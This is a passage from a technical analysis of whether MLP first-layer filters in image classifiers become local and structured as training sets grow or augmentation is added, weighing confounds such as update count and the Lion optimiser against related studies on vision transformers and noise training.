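To test for tiling, we need to recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. Ingrosso and Goldt's method uses the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase. Moving a pattern changes the phases but not the magnitudes. They scale each filter so that its squared weights add up to one, and then compare the magnitudes of two filters k and l:

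q(k, l) = (1/D) Σ |w̃ₖ| |w̃ₗ|

Here w̃ is the Fourier transform of the filter, and the sum runs over all its waves. Two copies of a local pattern at different positions have an overlap of exactly 1, even if they share no pixels. This holds for any two positions in Ingrosso and Goldt's artificial images, which wrap around at the edges. In photographs it holds only if the pattern fits inside the image at both positions. Ingrosso and Goldt used 1 − q as a distance and grouped the filters by repeatedly merging the most similar groups, which separated the local filters from the wave-like ones.

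Even unrelated filters have a high overlap because the magnitudes are never negative. Two independent noise filters have an overlap of about π/4, or 0.79. A single bright pixel contains all waves at equal strength and has an overlap of about 0.89 with noise. An overlap of 0.8 is therefore not evidence of a shared pattern, and the test is meaningful only for filters that we already know to be local. The test also treats a pattern, its negative and its upside-down copy as identical.

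A stricter test is to slide one filter across the other and record the largest overlap, which is the sum of the products of their weights. Copies of the same pattern again score 1, but two noise filters of 64 × 64 pixels score only about 0.055. This test also distinguishes a pattern from its negative.

The test requires filters to be copies of one another and the copies to cover the image. Pellegrini and Biroli counted how many connections each pixel kept and found more near the centre and the edges of the photographs, so local filters need not be spread evenly. In a wide layer, coverage by all the filters together is weak evidence of structure, because random placement can also produce it. If 1,024 patches of 8 × 8 pixels lay at random positions in a 64 × 64 image, each pixel would belong to about 16 of them. Coverage should therefore be checked among filters of the same kind. Sixty-four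 identical patches of this size could cover the image exactly once, whereas placing them at random would leave about 37% of the pixels uncovered.

### What a grid of 25 pictures can show

A good picture of a filter shows whether it is smooth, has stripes or an edge, or contains a conspicuous spot. Large differences of these kinds between two networks should be visible in 25 randomly chosen filters. Weak structure is harder to see. A neighbour correlation of 0.05 would be difficult to notice, even though it would be more than four standard deviations from zero for a noise filter with 4,096 weights.

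Twenty-five filters that are each 8 pixels wide cannot tile the image, because they cover at most 1,600 of its 4,096 pixels (39%) even if none overlap. The share of filters that are local, their typical width and their range of positions must also be computed over the whole layer. An average is not enough, because a few very local filters can raise the mean IPR while the rest stay noisy.

We compare each measure with its value in two baselines. The first is the network's own initial weights, which are noise of the right distribution and size. The second is the trained filters with the pixels shuffled within each filter, keeping the three colours together, which removes the spatial arrangement of the weights. This shuffle does not change the IPR, so the IPR can show only that training has concentrated the weights. Shuffling does remove the excess of near pairs found in local filters and the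 neighbour correlation found in smooth ones.

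## What happens to the filters as the training set grows

Bachmann and colleagues judged by eye, without computing any of these measures, that the filters became more structured and more local as the training set grew. They may well be right about the trend, but a network that makes the same number of passes through a larger training set also gets more weight updates, which could produce much of the same change.

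### Two designs and one training recipe

The experiments used two MLP designs. In both, the first layer multiplies the 12,288 pixel values by a weight matrix to produce a shorter list of numbers, typically 1,024. Each later layer of the standard MLP normalises the numbers it receives, shifting and rescaling them for each image so that their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. It then multiplies them by another weight matrix and applies a nonlinear function.

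The bottleneck MLP consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input z:

z + W₂ σ(W₁ LN(z))

LN is the normalisation, W₁ expands the list to four times its length, σ is the nonlinear function, and W₂ returns the list to its original length. Bachmann and colleagues trained bottleneck MLPs with 6 or 12 blocks, 256, 512 or 1,024 first-layer units, and between 9 and 124 million parameters. They accept that these additions introduce some inductive bias but consider it negligible. None of this bias depends on the positions of pixels, so the shuffling argument still holds.

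The full training set, the cleaned version of ImageNet-21k, has 11,801,680 images in 11,230 classes, according to the code that Bachmann and colleagues published. They made smaller sets by taking the same proportion of images from every class, so a change in the mix of classes can't explain any difference between the filters. The number of examples per class does fall, from an average of about 1,050 in the full set to about 10 in a 1% sample.

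To study how accuracy depends on scale, they trained on these subsets for 50 to 800 epochs (passes through the training set), in batches of 16,384 images. They used label smoothing with a strength of 0.3, so the network's target for each image puts 70% of the probability on the labelled class and spreads the other 30% evenly over all classes. Every run used augmentation. The published code takes a random crop covering 8% to 100% of the image's area and resizes it to 64 × 64 pixels.

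These runs used the Lion optimiser, which combines a running average of past gradients with the current gradient and uses only the sign of the result. Each update therefore moves every weight up or down by the same amount, the learning rate, which was 0.00001.

### What the pictures leave open

The appendix shows filters at random initialisation and after training with augmentation on datasets of several sizes. Neither the caption nor the text gives those sizes, the number of epochs or the network. Without the sizes, we can't tell how many images are needed for structure to appear, or whether the gains were already slowing at 12 million. The bottleneck MLP is the more likely network because most of the scaling experiments used it, but Bachmann and colleagues also trained standard MLPs on subsets of ImageNet-21k.

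What a single filter means depends on the network. In the bottleneck MLP, no nonlinear function acts on each first-layer unit separately. The normalisation acts on all units together, and the matrices that follow mix them. We could therefore replace the filters with weighted mixtures of one another, using any rotation that leaves the average of the units unchanged, and adjust the later weights to keep every output the same. A mixture of many local filters at different positions would cover the whole image. Plain gradient descent from Gaussian random weights would be almost as likely to produce a set of such mixtures as a set of local filters.

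Training with Lion could favour one over the other, because Lion updates each weight separately. So if the pictures show a bottleneck MLP, the filters' localisation may depend on the optimiser as well as on the training images. In the published code for the standard MLP, by contrast, each first-layer output passes separately through a nonlinear function after normalisation, which gives the individual filters a special role under any optimiser.

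### From more images to more structure

To conclude that more images cause more structure, we would need to know that the pictures represent the filters fairly, that the differences are larger than those between repeated runs, and that nothing else relevant changed along with the number of images.

The pictures are probably good enough to show that the filters changed, although taking the maximum over channels makes them weaker evidence of localisation. The appendix shows no repeated runs with different random starting weights, but this is probably a smaller problem. If training set size had no effect, four trained networks would fall in order of increasing structure by chance only one time in 24. Averages over a whole layer of filters should also vary little between runs. A grid of 25 filters varies more, so a small difference between two neighbouring training set sizes could be due to chance.

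A shuffled-pixel control is missing too, but shuffling the trained filters would provide one without any new training.

The most serious gap concerns the last condition. With 16,384 images per batch, one epoch takes 720 updates on the full training set, 72 on a tenth of the images and 7 on a hundredth. If Bachmann and colleagues trained all the networks for the same number of epochs, the network with the most images also had by far the most updates. Differences between the pictures could then come from longer training as well as from more images.

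### Why initial noise can outlast training

More updates can make filters look cleaner even if the additional images contain nothing new. A simple example is a single linear unit that outputs w·x and learns by plain gradient descent to minimize the squared error between its output and a target value.

Suppose we have subtracted the average image from every training image. Let wᵢ be the part of the filter that lies along principal component i, and λᵢ² the variance of the images along it. The components are uncorrelated, so each wᵢ changes independently of the others. With learning rate η and the squared error multiplied by one half, an update changes it by −ηλᵢ²(wᵢ − wᵢ*), where wᵢ* is the value that gives the smallest error. After t updates we get

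wᵢ(t) = wᵢ* + (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ (wᵢ(0) − wᵢ*)

The initial weight wᵢ(0) therefore survives in the proportion (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ. For small learning rates this is close to exp(−ηtλᵢ²), so only the product of the learning rate and the number of updates matters:

| Variance of the component | Noise left at ηt = 100 | Noise left at ηt = 1,000 | Noise left at ηt = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 0% | 0% |
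| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In photographs, the components with large variances are smooth patterns of light and dark, and those with small variances are fine-grained. Training therefore replaces the smooth part of the initial noise quickly and leaves the fine-grained part almost unchanged. Far more components are fine-grained than smooth, so if training completely replaced the noise in only the first 1,000 of the 12,288 components, about 92% of the noise's total squared weight would remain. The filter would look like a smooth pattern covered in grain, or like grain alone if the pattern were faint.

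Each column in the table requires ten times as many updates as the one to its left. We can get them by training on ten times as many images for the same number of epochs, or on the original images for ten times as many epochs. A large random sample of photographs has nearly the same variances as a sample ten times larger, so the noise fades equally fast either way.

When there are very few training images, their number itself affects the filters. A direction in which the centred training images do not vary has λᵢ² = 0, so the linear unit does not update its weight there, however long it trains. With 5,000 images, this is true of at least 7,288 of the 12,288 directions. A training set with more images than pixel values may have no such directions, and random crops add variation in new directions.

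Initial noise can also disappear from pictures of the filters without shrinking. Singh notes in the slides *what do neural network weights reliably learn?* that the weights sometimes grow during training, especially with the Adam optimiser, until the learned part dominates. Scaling the picture to full contrast then makes the noise too faint to see.

### What changes with Lion

These percentages don't apply to the networks of Bachmann and colleagues, because Lion's steps are not proportional to the gradient. If images had only two pixels and every training image were a multiple of (2, 1), the gradient would also be a multiple of (2, 1), and plain gradient descent would never change the filter in the perpendicular direction, (−1, 2). Lion keeps only the sign of each component, so it would step along (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which does change the filter in that direction. Lion can therefore change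 components that plain gradient descent would leave unchanged, and the linear unit illustrates only one possible reason for lasting noise.

With Lion, however, a weight cannot move further than the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, apart from a small effect of weight decay. The initial weights in the published code lie between about −0.009 and +0.009, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The table shows the furthest a weight could move if the learning rate stays at 0.00001. The 1% and 10% samples are examples, since the actual sizes are not stated.

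| Share of the training set | Epochs | Updates | Largest possible change in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 350 | 0.0035 |
| 1% | 800 | 5,600 | 0.056 |
| 10% | 50 | 3,600 | 0.036 |
| 10% | 800 | 57,600 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 50 | 36,000 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 800 | 576,000 | 5.8 |

After 50 epochs on the 1% sample, no weight can have moved by more than 0.0035, which is less than the standard deviation of the initial noise, so the filters would still look noisy. After 50 epochs on the full set, a weight could have moved by 40 times the largest initial weight. Pictures of the filters after 50 epochs would therefore go from noise to structure as the training set grows, even if the small sample contained all the information needed for structured filters.

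The limit matters less at 800 epochs, but most weights still move much less than the maximum because they change direction. If each step went up or down at random, a weight would typically end up 0.0007 from its starting value after 5,600 updates. Lion's running average makes successive steps more alike, so the real distance is between 0.0007 and the maximum. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly in every update, removes hardly any of the noise. At the strength Bachmann and colleagues used, it reduces the initial weights by about 0.6% over 576,000 updates.

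More updates can even make a filter smoother without helping the network classify images. The gradient for a filter is a weighted sum of training images, and neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values. If the gradients at two neighbouring pixels are roughly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.95, their signs agree in about 90% of updates, and Lion then moves the two weights in the same direction. Even steps that varied at random from one update to the next would leave smooth blotches in the filter.

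This mechanism does not explain localisation, because sums of whole photographs spread over the whole image. Training length therefore explains the increase in smoothness better than the increase in localisation. The published pictures also give weaker evidence for localisation than for any of the other properties.

### Separating images from updates

We can separate the effect of more updates from the effect of more varied images by training on different numbers of images for the same number of updates. For example, 80 epochs on the full training set and 800 epochs on a tenth of it both take about 57,600 updates. If both runs produced equally structured filters, the number of updates would explain most of the trend in the pictures. If the full set produced clearly more structured filters, the variety of the images would matter as well.

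The network with fewer images would train on each one ten times as often, so it might begin to memorise them. We should not correct for this, because it is one of the ways training set size can affect the filters.

This comparison would take little compute. Bachmann and colleagues report that one epoch on the full set takes about 250 seconds on a single graphics card for the bottleneck MLP with 6 blocks and 1,024 first-layer units. Each of the two runs would take less than six hours, and three repetitions of both would take about a day and a half. A third run, with 800 epochs on the full set, would show the effect of longer training on the same images and would take a little over two days.

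Part of this may be testable without training new networks, because Bachmann and colleagues offer networks trained on the full set for various numbers of epochs. Measuring the filters in several of these would show whether structure keeps increasing after a network has seen every image many times. If it did, training length would have an effect separate from the number of images. These networks cannot show what happens with fewer images, because they were all trained on the full set.

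We could also change the number of updates by changing the batch size, since halving the batch doubles the updates per epoch. But smaller batches also make the gradients noisier, so this would replace one confound with another. Bachmann and colleagues found that, for the same number of epochs, larger batches made their MLPs more accurate on a later task despite giving fewer updates. More updates therefore don't always improve accuracy, but this finding doesn't tell us how they affect the filters.

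Augmentation complicates the comparison with equal updates. With random crops, a network receives up to 80,000 different inputs whether we show it 100 images 800 times each or 1,000 images 80 times each. The comparison would therefore measure what more photographs contribute beyond more crops of the same ones. To measure what more inputs of any kind contribute, we would have to repeat it without augmentation. When Bachmann and colleagues compared filters, they left out augmentation only for training on the full set.

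### Accuracy as indirect evidence

The same experiments provide much more detailed results on accuracy. Bachmann and colleagues froze the trained networks, trained a linear classifier on their outputs, and measured its error on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. When the number of training examples N was the limiting factor, the error approximately followed a power law:

E(N) = a(b + N)^−0.35 + E∞

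Here a and b are fitted constants and E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Once N is much larger than b, ten times as many examples reduce the error above E∞ to about 45% of its previous value. The corresponding exponent for the number of parameters was about 1, so ten times as many parameters reduce the error above its limit to about 10% of its previous value. Halving this error takes roughly seven times as many examples or twice as many parameters.

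Because the error falls so slowly as examples are added, Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the number of examples limits MLPs more than the number of parameters does, as we would expect of networks without a spatial bias. Their results on how best to use additional computation support this. With training fixed at 50 epochs, the best use of ten times as much computation was to train on about 4.5 times as many examples with about 2.2 times as many parameters, whereas earlier work on transformers had found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2.

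The accuracy results do not support the idea that MLPs become more accurate with more data because their filters become more like those of a CNN. Accuracy depends on the whole network, and the later layers can improve while the first layer stays the same. Even 1,024 random filters preserve a good deal of information about an image, which later layers can learn to use. For example, Bachmann and colleagues trained a network on 12 million images without augmentation and called its filters largely structureless, but it still reached 43% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after fine-tuning, compared with 1% for guessing.

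Mixtures of a bottleneck MLP's filters can produce the same outputs as the original filters, so two of these networks can have exactly the same accuracy on every dataset even if one has local filters and the other has filters that cover the whole image.

The results on how accuracy scales with the training set partly share a confound with the pictures of the filters, because more examples at a fixed number of epochs also mean more updates. Accuracy and structure both increase with the size of the training set, but this could be because one causes the other or because longer training causes both.

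### Dataset size and locality in vision transformers

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the MLP pictures, with or without these controls. The closest evidence comes from vision transformers, which can combine information from any two image patches and must learn whether to give more weight to nearby ones.

Researchers measure this by the attention distance. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which computes its own weighted averages over the patches. A head's attention distance is the average distance between each patch and the others, weighted by the head's attention weights. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reports that some heads in the lowest layers had consistently small distances, while others attended to most of the image. The paper suggests that the local heads may serve the same function as the early layers of a CNN.

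In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared training sets by computing each head's attention distance over 5,000 images. Large transformers trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, had both local and global heads in their lowest layers. The same designs trained only on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million images, did not learn to attend locally in their lowest layers and were much less accurate.

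This result agrees with the trend that Bachmann and colleagues saw in MLPs, and it has the advantage of a numerical measure. However, their comparison isolates the effect of training set size better, because they drew all their subsets from one collection. Going from ImageNet to JFT-300M changes the kinds of images and labels as well as the number of images.

Attention distance also measures a different kind of locality. It depends on how a network combines patches when it processes particular images, while a first-layer filter is a fixed set of weights on pixels. A vision transformer's pixel filters cannot extend beyond one patch, no matter what images it is trained on, so their small size is not evidence that the training data made them local.

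The amount of data needed may depend on the network. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, point out that a smaller transformer studied by Raghu and colleagues, with 32 × 32 pixel patches, did become somewhat local on ImageNet-1k alone. They take this to mean that a model needs enough data for its capacity, and that locality does not appear at a fixed number of images. If MLPs behave similarly, we could not use a series of filter pictures from one network to work out how many images another network needs.

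Santiago Toledo and Martínez then kept each dataset fixed and changed the training procedure. They trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on three datasets of 50,000 to 100,000 small images. The basic procedure used random crops and flips. The modern one added label smoothing, automatic or random changes to the images, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels. With the modern procedure, attention in the early layers became more local on all three datasets.

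They measured attention distance as a fraction of the diagonal of the 8 × 8 grid of patches, so a head that attends equally to every patch scores about 0.42. On CIFAR-100, the most local head scored 0.316 with the basic procedure and 0.008 with the modern one. When they added or removed the components separately, every version with CutMix scored 0.024 or less, and every version without it scored at least 0.210. Local attention can therefore develop without hundreds of millions of images, at least in a small transformer.

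But with a score of 0.008, at least 92% of the head's attention must stay on the patch itself, because even the nearest neighbouring patch is at a distance of 0.10. The head therefore passes each patch on almost unmixed, unlike a CNN's local filter, which combines neighbouring pixels to detect an edge.

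## Whether augmentation does more than enlarge the training set

Bachmann and colleagues also drew 25 filters from each of two networks trained on the full set of about 12 million images. They called the filters of the network trained without augmentation largely structureless and saw no locality in them. The filters of the network trained with random crops, flips and MixUp looked more structured and local.

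Both networks trained on the same photographs, probably for the same number of weight updates, about 576,000. The paper gives 800 epochs for training on the full set and mentions no exception for the run without augmentation. If the number of updates was the same, longer training can't explain this difference, although it could explain much of the trend across training set sizes.

The plain network also trained for long enough to overwrite its initial noise. At the learning rate of the scaling experiments, Lion could have moved each weight by up to 5.8, more than 1,000 times the standard deviation of the initial weights. If the filters still look like noise after training, the network may have learned some of the noise from the data.

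### The accuracy gap

Augmentation also had a large effect on accuracy. The table gives results for a bottleneck MLP with 6 blocks and 1,024 first-layer units. In the first three rows, the network trained only on the dataset named in the column heading. In the last two, it trained first on the 12 million images (pre-training) and then on that column's dataset for another 50 epochs (fine-tuning). Tiny ImageNet contains small images from 200 ImageNet classes.

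| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training, no augmentation, 100 epochs | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| No pre-training, augmentation, 1,000 epochs | 70.1% | 48.3% | 27.2% | 28.7% |
| No pre-training, augmentation, 5,000 epochs | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.7% |
| Pre-training without augmentation | 69.9% | 43.0% | 47.1% | 15.2% |
| Pre-training with augmentation | 91.5% | 76.4% | 62.7% | 38.7% |

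Bachmann and colleagues find it remarkable that pre-training on 12 million plain images gave lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than training on CIFAR-10 alone with augmentation. The difference is 0.2 percentage points after 1,000 epochs of augmented training and 5.5 points after 5,000. It is larger on ImageNet-1k, but on Tiny ImageNet, pre-training on the plain images did better by at least 15.9 points.

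The paper does not state whether fine-tuning used augmentation. If it did not, the network trained only on CIFAR-10 had the advantage of seeing augmented CIFAR-10 images. This uncertainty doesn't affect the gap between the two pre-trained networks. When Bachmann and colleagues froze both networks and trained only a linear classifier on their outputs, they reached 65.1% and 87.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so most of the gap arises during pre-training.

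### Invariance or more examples

Bachmann and colleagues argue that augmentation not only gives a network more examples but also teaches it invariances, and that this acts as an indirect inductive bias. A network is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. For example, a network that sees a picture of a cat and its mirror image with the same label learns to ignore the difference.

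Their evidence is the comparison on CIFAR-10. The pre-training set has 236 times as many photographs as CIFAR-10, so if augmentation only added examples, we might expect plain pre-training to do much better. They also cite earlier work in which augmentation gave networks a useful learning signal even when the labels were random. Random labels contain no information about the classes, so the signal must come from the different versions of an image sharing one label.

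The argument fits crops and flips better than MixUp, which changes the label together with the image. It also compares numbers of photographs, but the network trained on CIFAR-10 alone had more different inputs, and they came from the test task. Training with augmentation uses 50 million versions of the CIFAR-10 images in 1,000 epochs and 250 million in 5,000 epochs. Plain pre-training uses only 11.8 million different inputs, each 800 times.

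The same objection applies to the pictures of the filters. Over 800 epochs, the augmented run uses about 9.4 billion altered views, hardly any of them identical, while the plain run repeats the same 11.8 million images. Specifying one of 11,230 classes takes about 13.5 bits, so labelling all the images takes roughly two bits for each of the network's 74 million parameters. The network could therefore plausibly memorise a large part of the training set. Its accuracy on the training images would show whether it did, but the paper doesn't report that accuracy.

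Memorisation could make the filters look like noise. Consider again a linear unit that minimises a squared error, and suppose that its targets are random numbers with standard deviation s. With N training images, where N is much larger than the number of pixel values, the best-fitting weight along principal component i has a typical size of

s / (λᵢ√N)

Although there is nothing to learn, chance correlations between images and targets still produce weights. These weights are 100 times as large for a component with variance 0.0001 as for one with variance 1. The low-variance components of photographs are fine-grained, so fitting these correlations adds fine-grained noise to the filter, even if none of the initial noise remains. More examples reduce this added noise. It would be about 1/28 as strong if each augmented view counted as a new photograph.

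Augmentation supplied 800 times as many inputs, but these help less than 800 times as many photographs would, because crops of one photograph overlap and show the same object. In the test with frozen networks, augmentation reduced the error on CIFAR-100 from 58.7% to 26.8%. Under the scaling law for training set size, which has an exponent of 0.35, the same improvement would take about 9 times as many photographs if the error could fall to zero, and about 140 times as many if it could fall no lower than 20%. Both figures are below 800, which suggests that additional examples could account for the whole gap in accuracy. This is only a rough check, because the exponent comes from runs with augmentation and might be different without it.

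### When crops replace photographs

For small filters, crops can replace new photographs almost completely. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) trained CNNs without labels on as little as one picture, using augmentation to expand it into a full training set. They cropped regions as small as a thousandth of the picture, resized them to a fixed size, rotated them by up to 35 degrees, flipped them and changed their colours.

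To compare these changes, they trained a small CNN on a single drawing as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They then froze the CNN and trained a linear classifier on the outputs of its first layer:

| Training of the first layer | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None (random filters) | 57.8% |
| One drawing, 50,000 identical copies | 57.9% |
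| One drawing with colour changes | 58.9% |
| One drawing with rotations | 61.4% |
| One drawing with crops of different sizes | 67.9% |
| One drawing with all three | 68.1% |
| All of CIFAR-10, with labels | 66.5% |

Crops alone provided nearly the whole benefit. Asano and colleagues also trained AlexNet on a single photograph with three different methods. A linear classifier on its first layer reached between 19.9% and 20.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 17.7% to 18.8% when the same methods used 1.28 million images. The first-layer filters showed edges and blobs of colour, much like those from training with labels. Deeper layers needed more than one picture. In the fifth layer, the networks trained on one picture reached at most 23.5%, compared with 50.5% for training with labels.

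These results favour the view that augmentation helps by supplying more examples, at least for CNNs. The photograph measures 2,560 by 1,920 pixels, enough for about 40,000 non-overlapping patches the size of AlexNet's 11 × 11 pixel filters, so for such filters it is already a large and varied dataset. The GAN's task also doesn't require two versions of one crop to produce the same features, so variety is a simpler explanation for its results than invariance.

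An MLP is a harder case because its filters cover the whole image, and crops of one photograph vary much less as whole images than as small patches. A CNN's filters are local by design, so these experiments also can't show what makes a filter local.

Crops may also affect the filters by making the training images smoother, apart from any effect on invariance or the number of examples. A crop of 8% of a 64 × 64 image is only about 18 pixels wide. If the training program takes its crops from images that are already this small, it must enlarge such a crop about 3.5 times, and the result contains little fine detail. Gradient descent builds filters out of training images, so smoother images could lead to smoother filters.

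### What shifts do to a linear unit

We can work out exactly how some of these changes affect a single linear unit. Let T_d x be the image x shifted by a displacement d, with pixels that leave on one side coming back on the other. The unit's output is a sum over all pixels, so it makes no difference whether we move the image one way or the filter the other way:

w · (T_d x) = (T₋d w) · x

The shift therefore changes the output by (T₋d w − w) · x. For a shift of one pixel, the bracket contains the differences between neighbouring weights. If the filter is smooth, these differences are small, and the output hardly changes for ordinary images.

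Training with random shifts penalises such changes, because the target y stays the same. For one image, the squared error averaged over all shifts equals

(w · x̄ − y)² + Var(w · T_d x)

where x̄ is the average of the shifted copies, a blurred version of the image. The first term is the error of the average output. The second is the variance of the output across shifts, which is zero only if the unit is completely invariant for that image.

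If the image statistics are the same at every position, which is roughly true of photographs, random shifts leave the covariance of the images unchanged and blur only the relationship between the pixels and the target. If shifts in opposite directions are also equally likely, augmentation blurs the best filter, changing it from w* to the average of T_d w* over all the shifts.

For example, shifts of up to 4 pixels in each direction average the filter over 9 × 9 pixel squares. In a 64 × 64 image, this keeps 97% of the amplitude of a horizontal or vertical wave with a period of 64 pixels, 56% at a period of 16, and 11% at a period of 4.

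Blurring smooths a filter but can't make it local. When it spreads a single bright pixel over a 9 × 9 patch, the filter's inverse participation ratio drops from 1 to 1/81. If every shift is equally likely, the filter becomes flat. Invariance to shifts is also compatible with filters that are waves across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt's simulations, on which Lufkin and colleagues build, instead link localisation to image statistics beyond pairwise correlations.

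Random shifts leave the covariance unchanged, so they also don't make the initial noise fade any faster under plain gradient descent. The same is true of flips if the image statistics are symmetrical, in which case the best filter becomes the average of the old one and its mirror image. If we first subtract the average image and the average target, MixUp reduces the covariance of the images and their covariance with the targets by the same factor. This leaves the best filter unchanged and only slows learning down.

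Independent Gaussian noise on every pixel works differently. If the noise has standard deviation σ, it adds σ² to the variance of every principal component, and the average squared error grows by σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The best weight along component i shrinks to

λᵢ² / (λᵢ² + σ²)

of its previous value. Components with a variance well above σ² hardly change, while those far below it almost disappear. The initial noise also fades faster, as exp(−ηt(λᵢ² + σ²)). With a noise variance of 0.01, a component with variance 0.0001 keeps only 0.004% of its initial noise at ηt = 1,000, compared with 90% without pixel noise.

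| Change to the training images | Best filter of a linear unit | Fine-grained initial noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random shifts | Blurred | Fades as slowly as before |
| Random flips | Averaged with its mirror image | Fades as slowly as before |
| MixUp | Unchanged | Fades more slowly |
| Independent pixel noise | Loses mostly fine grain | Fades quickly |

These results depend on a squared error and a single linear unit, and the last column also depends on plain gradient descent, so they don't apply directly to the networks that Bachmann and colleagues trained with Lion. They show that different augmentations can make filters look cleaner for different reasons. None of the four makes a linear unit's filter local, so the local filters in an MLP must depend on something this model leaves out, such as nonlinear functions or several units jointly producing the output.

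### Noise and shifts in small networks

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) tested augmentations one at a time on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The networks contain a bilinear layer, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the layer's input. Because the networks have no other nonlinear function, the score for a digit is exactly a sum of terms of the form a(v · x)², where x is the image, v is a pattern of pixels and a is a number. Each v can be drawn like a filter, although it belongs to a digit's score rather than to one first-layer unit.

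Without added noise, the main patterns had large weights on a few outlying pixels, which Pearce and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Adding Gaussian noise to the input removed these artefacts and left patterns that looked more like digits or strokes. The noise also reduced the effective number of pixels in a pattern, which they measured as (Σ|v|)² / Σv². Like the inverse participation ratio, this number doesn't depend on where the pixels lie, so a lower value shows that the weight is concentrated on fewer pixels but not that those pixels are close together.

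Random shifts of up to about 7 pixels turned the artefacts into smooth patches but did not prevent overfitting. We would expect this if shifts blur everything in the filter, including the parts that fit chance features of the data. Rotating or blurring the digits had similar effects. Perlin noise, which varies smoothly across the image, also did not remove the overfitting. This too fits the linear model, because smooth noise adds little variance to the fine-grained components.

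With large shifts, Pearce and colleagues found the same pattern in several places, as separate terms of the score, a result that goes beyond the linear model. A single linear unit can respond to a pattern in many positions only by blurring its filter, while a network with many patterns can use a different one for each position. Such copies are a first step towards tiling, but the evidence is a few pictures, and MNIST digits are simple strokes on a black background.

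The effect of noise may also depend on where it is added. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the same kind of network, reported that noise between the layers made the patterns easier to interpret. But Pearce and colleagues found that adding noise to the activations inside the network had no measurable effect, possibly because their networks have few layers.

For photographs, the best evidence on noise comes from *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023). They trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images after adding Gaussian noise to every pixel. Without noise, the first-layer weights looked random. Filters like those of cells in the visual system began to appear at a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and were clearest between 0.3 and 1.5. Some were oriented edges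 or stripes, and others had a small centre surrounded by a ring of the opposite sign.

Independent noise matters to the argument about invariance because it treats all pixels alike and contains no information about which ones are neighbours. If a network develops local filters when trained with such noise, their locality must come from the photographs. In that case, augmentation can help without moving any pixels or giving the network any information about their positions.

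Bricken and colleagues attribute the effect to the units' nonlinear function, which replaces negative values with zero. A unit whose weighted sum stays well below zero passes on no noise. The network therefore does best if each unit outputs zero for most images and responds strongly to a distinctive pattern. Increasing all of a unit's weights doesn't help, because the noise grows by the same factor as the signal. Weights on pixels irrelevant to the pattern only add noise, so training favours filters whose weights are near zero over most of the image.

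A standard approximation replaces weak noise with a penalty on how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. Bricken and colleagues report that training with this penalty produced neither the sparse activity nor the local filters. So at least in this setting, a general demand for stable outputs does not explain the filters.

Bricken and colleagues' networks reconstructed images, however, while those of Bachmann and colleagues classified them. Bricken and colleagues also trained classifiers and found that noise made fewer units active, though the effect was weaker than for reconstruction. Their main picture shows the 125 filters that responded most strongly to one image of a car, so we can't tell from it how common such filters were. They judged the filters by eye and report that the difference from random weights was difficult to quantify. The filters also looked more like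 those of visual cells after longer training, so the amount of training needed could depend on the noise level.

### Smooth filters that are not local

Strong augmentation does not always lead to local filters. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) started from a CNN with one convolutional layer of 9 × 9 filters and two fully connected layers. Replacing the convolution with a fully connected layer gave an MLP with about 256 million parameters. The study trained every network with augmentation. After ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the MLP's first-layer filters were smooth, with similar neighbouring weights, but dense, with large weights across much of the image.

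The same MLP developed local filters when Neyshabur used a training method called β-LASSO, which drives many weights to zero. Each update consists of two steps:

1. Move every weight θ against its gradient and also towards zero by a fixed amount: θ ← θ − η(gradient + c · sign(θ)).
2. Set θ to zero if its magnitude is below the threshold βc.

c controls the strength of the penalty. The surviving weights of a filter were close together but not side by side, perhaps because adjacent pixels contain nearly the same information. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was measured after 4,000 epochs. The locally connected network uses the same small patches as the CNN but doesn't share weights between positions.

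| Network | Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | Stochastic gradient descent | 78.63% |
| MLP | β-LASSO, β = 0 | 82.45% |
| MLP | β-LASSO, β = 50 | 85.19% |
| Locally connected network | Stochastic gradient descent | 85.86% |
| CNN | Stochastic gradient descent | 87.05% |

β-LASSO applies the same rule to every weight, so 50 scattered weights cost as much as 50 neighbouring ones. As with the pruned networks of Pellegrini and Biroli, the penalty explains why few weights survive, and the training images must explain why the survivors are neighbours. There are no filters from training without augmentation for comparison, so the locality could come from the photographs themselves or from the way augmentation alters them.

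*Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) used the same approach with a three-layer MLP and heavily augmented CIFAR-10 images, but added a further penalty that encourages weights to take equal values. With this penalty, the first layer learned local patterns that recurred at different positions across the image, much as in a convolution.

It isn't clear why Bachmann and colleagues saw local filters without any such penalty. They had 236 times as many photographs and a different optimiser, and either could matter. But the channel maximum can also make a filter look more local than it is, so some of their filters might be smooth and dense like those Neyshabur found. Measuring the energy of each pixel in the filters of their published networks would show whether they are.

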